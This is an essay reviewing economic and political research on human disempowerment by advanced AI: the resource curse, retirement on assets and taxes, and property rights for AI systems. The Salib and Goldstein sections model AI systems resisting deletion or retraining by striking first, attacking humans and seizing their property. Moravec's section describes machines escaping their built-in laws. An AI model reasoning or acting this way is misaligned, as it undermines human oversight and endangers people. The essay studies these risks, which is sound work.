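Oil has had roughly the political effect the argument predicts, at least in autocracies. Ross (2015) concludes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, from a large body of research, that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

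Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with and without oil differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. They followed the same countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and found that oil had no strong effect on democratisation until the 1970s. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least 100 dollars' worth per person a year. With a threshold of 500 dollars, the difference was fivefold. They argue that the effect appeared because governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts in the 1970s, whereas foreign companies had previously taken most of the profits.

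Oil seems to have strengthened autocrats once the money reached the state, and a government that taxed AI profits to support its citizens would be collecting the same kind of money. Letting the companies keep the profits would avoid this problem, but it would leave citizens without the income and give the companies more power.

The evidence that such income can undo an established democracy is much weaker. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable and others find no such benefit. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana among the resource-rich countries that have done well. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so the comparison is more worrying for people who have little say now than for people in countries like Norway.

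However, Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show what happens to a democracy that no longer needs them. Qatar is closer to that case because foreigners do most of the work there. Its citizens have little political power but live very comfortably, which suggests that losing influence need not lead to poverty. But Qatar's rulers still rely on other people to run and defend the country.

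Oil stays in the ground, but *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) predicts that companies will be able to move AI profits between countries. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), AI firms that gain pricing power raise their excess profits from about an eighth of output towards a quarter or more, and foreigners come to own nearly all of the capital. A country in that position could lose its wage income without gaining the kind of revenue an oil state collects.

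### Why obedient AI systems may not prevent it

Humans could lose influence even if nobody wants them to. Suppose each of ten countries can gain 5 units of income by letting AI systems run its economy. Each handover also does harm equal to 1 unit to each of the ten, because it increases competitive pressure and makes human influence harder to restore. A country that goes ahead is 4 units better off than if it had held back, whatever the others do. But if all ten go ahead, each gains 5 units and loses 10, which leaves it 5 units worse off than if none had. A country that then reversed its decision alone would lose another 4. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes this kind of process as a vicious cycle of voluntary handovers.

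Obedient AI systems would not change these numbers, because each would be doing what its own government asked. The same can happen on a single street. A landlord's AI system raises the rent as far as the market allows, a tenant's system finds her a cheaper flat two hours away, and a developer's system persuades the council to replace the building with a data centre. Each system has served its user well, but their combined effect is that nobody lives on the street any more.

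How much influence humans keep also depends on whom AI systems obey. A system that works for a tax office may serve the office rather than the minister, who could end up just signing the system's decisions. The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the example doesn't show that rulers lose power without a fight, since Charles I was executed after losing a civil war and James II lost his throne after an invasion.

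A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it and, in stronger versions of the idea, helps them do so. Corrigibility would make handovers much easier to reverse, but only for whoever has the right to make corrections. For a company's AI, that is the company, which may fear losing customers if it slows down.

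### Whether owners, voters and leaders could stop it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the process would disempower everyone. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If they do, competition among copies may drive their wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax anything above that. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate, and can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs.

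Ownership is very unequal, though, and the notes accept that power could end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials. They estimate that everyone losing power, despite technically aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is good. It makes little difference to a bookkeeper who owns no shares whether a few hundred people hold power or nobody does, because she has none in either case.

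Owners, too, are less safe than they seem. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if she had no other way to support herself, she would depend entirely on the state to protect those savings. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

The strongest point in the notes is that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI system whether they were about to lose control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. In the example of the ten countries, a treaty against the handover would leave each country 5 units better off than if all ten went ahead with it.

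This works only if leaders ask the question and act on the answer. Some might be content to stay rich and powerful for life and then leave their companies to AI. The notes describe a world in which about 20 AI companies compete for customers who take warnings as attacks on their status and prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. Truthful AI would exist, but most people would not use it.

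Another question in the notes is whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might govern better. That may be true of many decisions, but a handover would be graceful only if people agreed to it, stayed secure and kept enough say to change its terms.

Ordinary people would have AI advisers too, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Someone who lost her disability benefit could get expert help with an appeal for almost nothing. This would give her more influence, but only if a court could overrule the government. Advisers can help people use the power they still have, but they can't make the state depend on its citizens again.

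### Weak institutions and popular resistance

Some critics doubt that institutions now serve people well enough for the argument's first step to hold. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. Once they accounted for the wishes of rich people and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own, though these citizens often got what they wanted because rich people wanted it too.

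Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want, not that they are just. Still, if people have less influence than the argument assumes, they also have less to lose and less ability to correct mistakes. Their ability to follow public affairs may also be declining for reasons other than AI. The share of American adults who can read only simple texts at best rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, too early for AI to be the main cause. A society that starts from this position would probably find gradual disempowerment harder to stop.

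Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the opposite complaint, that the argument underestimates people. He says it includes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the protests, strikes and political movements that could slow or reverse the process. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and in China the Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither would necessarily follow the American path.

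He is right that people rarely accept such changes quietly. English textile workers destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, though neither revolt had much lasting effect. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios needed them to write new shows, and would have had much less reason to settle if AI systems had been able to write those shows just as well.

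## Retirement: humans living on assets and transfers

People whose work nobody needs can't win a strike as the screenwriters did, and they have to live on property or payments from others. Moravec's pension for all of humanity is probably the oldest detailed plan for such a life. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to match human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and paid work to have largely disappeared by about 2050.

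### Moravec's pension plan

Moravec worried about how money would circulate. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, people move into services and increasingly entertain one another. But musicians can buy bread only if some of the money spent on bread comes back to them, and the robots that make the bread don't spend money on music. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still collect dividends, and everyone else would live by serving them, like the townspeople around a feudal court. Moravec thought voters would refuse to live that way.

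In the early 1980s James Albus, who ran automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec proposed expanding American social security, which began as a savings scheme but in practice pays retirees out of current workers' wages. As the number of workers fell, the government would have to top it up from general taxes, which would increasingly come from robot companies. The government could keep lowering the retirement age until people were retired from birth.

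Under the plan, companies pay taxes, governments use them to pay pensions, people spend the pensions on the companies' products, and the companies use that revenue to pay the next year's taxes. Moravec expected taxes to be the companies' biggest expense and human customers their main source of income. They would have to compete for those customers with new medical treatments, works of art and trips around the solar system. As a group, though, the companies would only be getting their own money back. If they could sell to one another instead, as machines can in Korinek's model, they would be better off without the taxes and the human customers those taxes support.

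Moravec therefore wanted companies that had no wish to leave. Only humans would vote, so they alone would set taxes. Engineers would build corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, into the robots' basic motives so that companies would have no desire to cheat. If one went rogue anyway, police clauses would make the others withhold their services or use force. Antitrust clauses would make overgrown companies split up before they became too strong for the rest.

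He saw that these restraints had weaknesses. Robots might interpret the laws creatively, so people would need time to get the wording right. And companies that studied their customers closely enough could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". This is a serious problem for the plan because the customers are also the voters, and a company that can persuade them to buy its products can probably also persuade them to support lower corporate taxes.

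Taxes and competition would also push companies into space. Voters would heavily tax large, dangerous facilities on Earth, whereas a few robots on an asteroid could build a research centre out of local rock and send its designs home by radio. If the parent company then went bankrupt, the centre would have no customers, taxes or supervisor, and it could redesign itself until its built-in laws no longer mattered. In a 1995 interview with Wired, Moravec called the result "superintelligent wildlife" and expected it to turn all the material around it into machines.

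He did not expect the retirement to last. In space, stronger machines would eat any neighbour that fell behind, and he thought the same might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long. He suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but he didn't explain how heavily taxed companies on Earth would hold off faster-growing machines in space. He gave no end date, but he placed the comfortable retirement around 2050 and the spread of free machines in 2100 and beyond, so the secure period might be as short as 50 years.

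Even before then, humans would have little control over the companies except through taxes. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected entire corporations without human employees or investors. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his book *Robot*, describes companies that people own "only nominally" and compares retired humans to animals in a nature preserve.

### Hanson's rich minority

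Retirees could also rely on shares instead of votes. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world in which most workers are brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular people's brains that are accurate enough to do those people's jobs. Hanson thought ems might arrive within about a century, before other AI could do nearly all jobs, though progress since 2016 makes that order look unlikely.

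In Hanson's scenario, employers can copy workers cheaply, so they copy fewer than a thousand very productive people until there are trillions of ems. Competition among the copies drives wages down to little more than the cost of running one. Humans can't live on such wages, but they own investments in the em economy, and these double in value as the economy does, every month or so.

Econlib's *What the Future Holds* sums this up with the slogan "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who argued that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful. The machines have to get by on their wages, while humans live well on land, capital and the robots they own. If machines feel anything, nearly every mind in the world would be poor. The slogan also applies only to humans who own something.

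Hanson accepts that humans could starve if they do not arrange enough assets, insurance or charity before wages fall. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), the change could take as little as five years once it began, so he advises people to prepare rather than wait for clear signs. When investments grow very fast, having some matters more than the amount. A bookkeeper with 1,000 dollars in investments that double every month would have about 4 million after a year. If her investments returned only 30 per cent a year, she would need about 31,000 dollars to buy the World Bank's healthy diet at 2025 prices while spending 5 per cent of her savings annually.

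Insurance would suit people who can't save that much. The bookkeeper could pay a small premium now for a policy that pays out if wages collapse. Her insurer would have to hold assets that gain value when wages collapse, such as shares in chip makers. An insurer that had lent its money to wage earners would go bankrupt just as its policyholders made their claims.

Shareholders wouldn't be completely safe either. Ems would typically think about a thousand times as fast as humans, so they would experience about 2,000 years in two calendar years, enough time for many wars and revolutions. Hanson considers this instability the main long-run risk to humans. He thinks the em era might last only a year or two and doesn't know what would follow. He thinks it's reasonable to hope that ems would leave retired humans in peace, but those humans' shares would keep their value only while the em economy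 survived.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Neither Moravec nor Hanson calculates how long human savings would last, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose humans own 10 per cent of all capital and AI systems own the rest. Capital earns 30 per cent a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while humans spend 5 points of their return and reinvest the other 25. After 50 years, the two fortunes have grown by factors of

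$$1.25^{50} \approx 70{,}000 \qquad\qquad 1.30^{50} \approx 498{,}000$$

After 50 years, humans are about 70,000 times richer, but their share of capital has fallen from 10 to about 1.5 per cent. (It is 1.4 per cent if total capital, rather than just the AI systems' part, grows by 30 per cent a year.) After a century, their share is about 0.2 per cent. Spending slows the growth of human wealth only slightly each year, but the difference compounds. If humans spent one percentage point of their annual return instead of five, they would still own 7 per cent after 50 years.

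How well people could live on this wealth depends on what they need to buy. The price of a fixed factor such as land could rise as fast as total capital.

| Compared with the start, after 50 years | Constant population | Population growing by 2 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goods whose price stays the same, per person | 70,000 times as much | 26,000 times as much |
| Land, if its price rises with total capital, per person | 15 per cent as much | 6 per cent as much |

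Population growth has little effect on how many robots or films each person can buy, but it has much more effect on how much land they can buy. People who rent their homes and buy their food could therefore become very rich on paper while becoming less able to afford housing and food. Those who already own enough land avoid this as long as they keep it, which is the reason for making some land and energy rights unsellable.

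### Who owns the capital

The example treats humanity as one investor, but people own very different amounts. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys it. Piketty reasoned that the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, so when rich families bought more machines, the return on machines fell and wages rose. This check on inequality ends once machines can operate without workers.

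After that, nearly everything eventually belongs to those who started out rich, saved the most and invested for long-term growth. Many people would start with nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorer half hold about 1 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own.

The poorer half of Americans also have about half their wealth in housing, which may be the wrong kind of property to own in a machine economy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Machines could use the pasture for solar panels, but a family home in Kansas City is of little use to them. The fastest-growing companies may also be closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now, and the people who can buy into these firms while they are young are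 mostly founders, early employees and large investors.

Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported equipment with their own cheap labour. When Blair asked about the Third World, Moravec pointed to Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates and hoped that other countries could live on taxes from robot companies too. Natural resources alone would bring them little income, because only about 5 per cent of the world's income goes to the owners of such resources, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

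The argument has drawn a lot of criticism. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that it involves many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economists writing about AI often rely on assumptions they don't state or even notice.

The crucial assumption behind retirement is that humans will keep owning capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes this assumption. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, summarises the reasons: rapid change creates new kinds of capital, outsiders can't tell which of them to buy, and AI systems will know more than human investors. Even a moderate disadvantage would matter. If humans in the example earned 20 per cent instead of 30 and still spent 5 points, their share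 after 50 years would be about 0.02 per cent. They would still be about 1,000 times richer than at the start, so this would be more of a disaster for their influence and access to land than for their supply of manufactured goods.

Trammell and Patel assume that people can hire AI advisers as good as anyone else's. Such advisers would remove most of the disadvantage if they were loyal and everyone could buy the best investments, but the growth of private firms suggests that some people may not be able to.

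### Funds and taxes

Private savings can't support people who have none, so most plans for a secure retirement add public money. The main options differ in whom they cover and what could end them.

| | Covers | Who pays | Across borders | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private savings | People who own enough before wages fall | The savers themselves | People can invest abroad if foreign law protects them | Overspending, bad investments or expropriation |
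| Public fund with dividends | Citizens of the country that owns it | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | The fund can buy foreign shares, but foreigners get no dividend | A government that cuts the dividend or spends the capital |
| Tax on fixed factors | Whomever the government chooses to pay | Owners of land and other resources | Land can't leave, but some countries have little of value | Repeal, or loss of the territory |
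| Tax on AI | Whomever the government chooses to pay | Owners of AI systems, or the systems themselves | Companies can move to countries with lower taxes | Repeal, capital flight, or AI systems that refuse to pay |

A public fund that buys shares before AI transforms the economy works like insurance. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain that its returns would stay modest if AI stalled but would probably rise if AI took over most work, just when governments would collect much less from wage taxes. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share exceptional profits, and Universal Basic Capital, which gives people their own shares in AI companies. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes "social automation funds".

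Giving people shares they can sell is riskier than it was when Albus suggested it. Moravec assumed that anyone who squandered their stock could work for others. With AGI, that work might not pay for food, and Trammell and Patel expect that people who spend their capital, and any heirs, will find it almost impossible to recover. They suggest that governments might have to limit how much of their capital people can spend. A fund that pays dividends but never hands out the shares has the same effect.

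Alaska has run such a fund on oil money since 1976. It holds about 80 billion dollars, or more than 100,000 dollars per resident. Nearly every resident receives a yearly dividend, which was 1,000 dollars in 2025. The state constitution protects the capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the following year. Alaskans still had their wages and could vote him out. Retirees who lived entirely on a dividend would need much stronger protection, because the state would no longer need their work or their taxes.

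### Taxes on land and spending

A land tax is hard to avoid, because owners can't move land abroad. Korinek and Lockwood expect other fixed factors to become worth taxing too, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce. But the tax can't raise more than the land earns, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it brought in. Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax base of about 5 per cent of income is too small to stop inequality from growing.

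The tax could still prevent an absolute loss, since 5 per cent of an economy that had grown more than twentyfold would exceed today's entire income. Land's share of income would rise if machines filled the world with solar panels and factories, so the tax would raise more when people needed it most. The difficult period would come earlier, if wages fell before the economy had grown much.

In that period Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing what people spend.

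A 25 per cent tax on purchases adds 25 dollars to a 100-dollar purchase, so it takes 20 per cent of total spending, including the tax. If a fifth of that spending escapes the tax, the share falls to 16 per cent. The tax reaches old fortunes as well as new income when their owners spend them, and it doesn't discourage saving. Evasion would matter more than it does now, because there would be fewer wages to tax instead.

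By the same reasoning, a tax on chatbot subscriptions is better than a tax on computing hardware. The subscription tax falls on consumers' spending, while the hardware tax also falls on hospitals and factories, which raises their prices and discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore reserve taxes on computing and robots mainly for a later stage. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* opposes any use of a computing tax to fund a basic income, arguing that the forecasts behind the idea are oversimplified and overconfident.

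Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, worries more about how people would live than about how to raise the money. He doubts that a large basic income would help societies cope with mass loss of work, and suggests subsidising work instead, including meaningful tasks that nobody pays for today. Part of workers' wages would then be a transfer, so they would depend on the government much as pensioners do.

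### Harvesting the growth of AI

A tax on spending fails if the owners of capital don't spend. In the worked example, AI systems hold more than 98 per cent of capital after 50 years and reinvest all their earnings, so the tax would collect nothing from them. Korinek and Lockwood compare their capital to a growing tree, from which humans must decide how much to harvest each year:

$$c = \tau\gamma AK \qquad\qquad K' = (1-\tau)\gamma AK$$

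K is the AI's capital this year and K′ its capital next year. Each unit of capital becomes A units after a year, including the original. The AI spends part of the total on its own goals and leaves a fraction γ, which the government taxes at the rate τ. Humans consume the revenue, c. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow.

If people get the same benefit from each doubling of their consumption, the best tax rate is

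$$\tau^* = 1 - \beta$$

where β is the weight that people give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. With a common estimate of 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent, however productive the AI is. If people care less about extra consumption as they grow richer than this assumes, fast growth justifies a higher rate. In one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples, where capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax, it is about 11 per cent.

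Even at the lower rate, the tax would provide more than the property in the worked example. Humans who own a tenth of all capital and spend 5 per cent of it live on 0.5 per cent of the total in the first year. Humans who own nothing but collect a 4 per cent tax of this kind get 5.2 per cent, about ten times as much. The ratio is still nearly ten after 50 years, although the tax slows growth. For retirees, an enforceable right to tax could therefore be worth more than a substantial shareholding.

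The right is much harder to enforce than the model implies. The model has one government and one AI entity, which can't hide its wealth or move abroad. Real companies can do both, and Moravec expected that communities would lose companies if they taxed them too heavily. Trammell and Patel show that fast growth makes this worse, because owners can move their capital by building their next factory elsewhere. If an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, the investor can redirect new investment to the other. The other country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent, but within a year at 100 per cent.

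Moravec wanted international rules to make robot companies pay taxes wherever they settled. Countries can sometimes enforce such rules on a tax haven. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed access to a far larger economy, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

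Taxing AI systems that nobody controls is even harder, and Weinzierl asks why they would allow it. He is much less worried if humans remain in charge, since most countries already tax profits and dividends, partly to keep public support for the economic system. Korinek and Lockwood's model also covers a version of that case, in which the "AI entity" stands for a few owners who already consume all they want. Collecting the tax is then a political struggle between people, though the owners may control most of the machines.

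Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some bargaining power even after the economy stops needing them, because they could still do damage. The commenter who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten states that run on machines. If the threat worked, those states would have a reason to want fewer people or to confine the ones they had. This reply seems right, so retirees would need a form of security that doesn't make them dangerous to the systems that support them.

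## Property rights for AI systems as a basis for peace

Retired humans would be safer if the AI systems around them had something to lose by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, propose giving independent AI systems some of the rights corporations already have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their full argument, published in the Virginia Law Review in June 2026, concerns only human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer or deserve anything.

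### Why humans and AI systems might attack each other

The proposal is meant for systems of moderate power. Such systems pursue goals of their own, can anticipate what people will do, and have some chance of escaping human control, but an open conflict would still be dangerous for them. Humans can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one would have little to fear from humans.

Suppose a company owns a system of moderate power whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent. A replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent would be worth much more, so the company has good reason to delete or retrain the old system. The law allows this, and the police would help if the system resisted. The company owns all the system's time and everything it earns, so the system can't pursue its goals independently, and it can't pursue them at all once it has been deleted. It therefore has good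 reason to act first.

Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AI systems as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AI systems, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Either side would try to make its victory permanent, since a partly defeated opponent could strike back.

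| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans ignore AI systems | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If AI systems hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AI systems face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

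Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on three assumptions: a winner gains the resources that the loser would have used, striking first is better than defending, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. These assumptions may not hold. For example, AI systems might depend on people to run power stations while people depend on AI systems to run hospitals. If each side then expected less than 3,000 from a surprise attack, neither would have a reason to break the peace, even without new rights.

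If the dilemma is real, threatening AI systems with punishment won't help, because a system that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to fear from a court.

### Why a right not to be harmed would be fragile

An obvious remedy is to prohibit people from deleting AI systems or changing their goals, but let owners put them to work. In one version of the model, AI systems with this protection get a payoff of 1,500 if they obey, and humans get 3,500. AI systems then prefer obeying to war, which would give them 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting AI systems to leaving them alone, which would give humans 3,000.

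The arrangement works only if there is enough to share. AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving AI systems alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. The property right divides only what humans would have gained from a one-sided attack. If that gain were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both.

AI systems would also have to believe that humans will keep respecting the right. Every improvement in the treatment of AI systems takes something away from humans, so humans would be more tempted to abolish a more generous right. Humans who expect AI systems to grow stronger also have a reason to attack while they can still win. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens.

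### How trade could make peace worth more

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI system could develop a vaccine in exchange for the use of people's computers. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side received its part first could refuse to deliver the other, so each might be unwilling to go first. A court solves this problem by making a side that breaks the contract compensate the other.

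Contracts would be of little use to AI systems without the other two rights. If AI systems couldn't own property, their owners could confiscate whatever they earned. If they couldn't sue, people could negotiate by threatening to destroy them.

Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, peace between humans and AI systems would rest on the prospect of many small contracts, such as one for a vaccine, all of which an attack would end. Each contract would be small enough to enforce, whereas nobody could enforce a mutual promise never to attack, because the winner of a war would control any courts that survived. In their model, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 5,000, so trade has brought in more than an attack would after 1,667 rounds.

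This calculation gives a deal in the distant future the same weight as a deal today. The article acknowledges this in a note and says that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but sometimes no number of rounds is enough. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade worth v a round has a total value of

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta}$$

With v at 3, this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. That is plausible if a round lasts a day, since it means discounting the future by about 20 per cent a year, but much less plausible if a round lasts a year.

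Peace depends on continued trade being worth more to an AI system than seizing human property, as an example with smaller, invented numbers shows. Suppose trade with humans is worth 1 a period to the system and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Continued trade is then worth 20. If the system could gain 15 by seizing everything humans own, it does better by keeping the peace. But if human output halves and the value of trade falls in proportion, continued trade is worth only 10, and the system does better by seizing the property.

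The AI system would do best to attack while humans were still useful, once it expected the value of trade to stay below 0.75 a period. If that value fell by 2 per cent each period, this would happen after about 15 periods. Humans who saw this coming would have a reason to attack earlier, which would give the AI system a reason to attack earlier still. Cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's model therefore requires a game with no fixed end.

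Patience doesn't necessarily favor peace. Suppose the 15 comes from seizing property that yields 1.25 a period, worth 25 in total, and losing 10 in the war. If δ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, trade becomes worth 100 and seizure 115, because the system loses the 10 only once but keeps the property. This matters because Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI systems to be more patient than people.

Once people no longer produce anything, an AI system could attack them without losing anything they have to offer. People could sell their land and other resources, but only until AI systems owned as much as they wanted. Renting out land doesn't solve the problem, because an AI system could seize the land and use it without paying rent. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal stops working at this point.

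They think it could be a long way off, because humans may keep a comparative advantage in some work. This depends on what AI systems are short of. A system short of chips could gain by hiring people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to work. A system short of energy would do better without people, who use energy for food and heating. The article suggests that a very capable AI system might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But a system able to build them could probably also build maintenance robots, which would compete with the people it had hired.

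### What each side could gain by bargaining

Humans with nothing to sell might still be safe if a war would destroy enough resources. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. Changing the numbers in this example shows how much humans could still bargain for as they became weaker.

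| AI systems' chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | Least that humans would accept | Most that AI systems would let humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 8 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 20.8 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |

Humans who would almost certainly lose a war with AI systems could still keep a fifth of everything if the war would be destructive, but only about 2 per cent if the AI systems could win with little destruction.

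Humans could strengthen their position by preparing to destroy something that AI systems need more than people do. The article suggests a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would give AI systems more to lose by attacking humans, but it would also give them a reason to disarm humans, much like the threats of sabotage that Trammell and Patel consider.

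Bargaining becomes harder when one side expects to grow weaker. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and AI systems have a 50 per cent chance of winning today but will have a 90 per cent chance later. If humans fight now, they can expect 40 per cent of the original resources. If they wait, AI systems will let them keep 28 per cent at most, because AI systems could expect 72 per cent from fighting. Humans therefore have a reason to fight now, despite the destruction.

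Trade can remove that reason by making the total grow. If the total grew by more than about 43 per cent in the meantime, 28 per cent of it would be worth more than 40 per cent of today's total. But humans might get only the 8 per cent they would accept as a minimum, in which case the total would have to grow to more than five times its current size. Trade can therefore overcome the Thucydides trap, as Salib and Goldstein hope, but only if it produces a lot of growth and humans get a reasonable share.

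### A case for sparing people who produce nothing

*The case for AI property rights*, by Assadi, gives a different argument for the same rights, one that doesn't require AI systems to need human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company whose founders expect living standards to rise as wages collapse. The humans in his scenario can live entirely off their property, as Hanson's retired humans do. The AI systems leave that property alone because they own property too, and taking it from humans would make everyone's property less secure.

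He compares the humans to Alaskans, whose property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win a war over it. But then every other state would wonder whether it was next, and people would stop investing.

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which Russia's Bolshevik government nationalised industry without compensation and seized farmers' produce from 1918 to 1921. In AXRP's *48*, a 2026 podcast interview with the host Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. However, Russia was also in a civil war after years of fighting in the First World War. The Bolsheviks also attacked property in general, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if only one group lost its property.

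Assadi's argument has three premises:

1. Many AI systems own property, and none of them can rule alone.
2. Each of them fears that it could be the next to lose its property.
3. They have no safe way to single out humans.

### Could one AI system, or a united group, take over?

If one AI system could overpower everyone else, it would not need a system of property. Assadi thinks this could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Whether it does depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above one and fades if it is below one.

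Assadi puts the probability of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. The available estimates of how much progress research produces are very noisy, and most come from periods when researchers were also getting more chips and data. An explosion would have to happen with roughly the chips that already existed, so he expects research to produce less progress than those estimates suggest.

A group of AI systems that always acted together could also do without property rights. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because each may hide what it can do and neither can fully commit to what it will do later. This reply is convincing for AI systems with different goals, but less so for copies of the same model, because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, millions of copies with identical goals could behave like a single decision-maker. A market with millions of AI owners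 might therefore contain only a few independent ones.

### Would AI systems fear being next?

In the AXRP interview, Filan suggests that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing, so systems that did useful work would have no reason to worry about losing theirs. Assadi answers that newer systems will eventually make today's best ones obsolete. An AI system that hopes to live off its savings wouldn't want a rule that lets others take property from those who produce nothing.

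Filan then imagines an economy in which the strongest possible AI systems do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. Assadi thinks the strong systems might still spare humans, because the weaker ones could respond to expropriation by striking or demanding higher pay. Filan objects that the strong systems could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could destroy those computers first. He adds that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple tasks, so the strong systems would have to replace the ones they killed.

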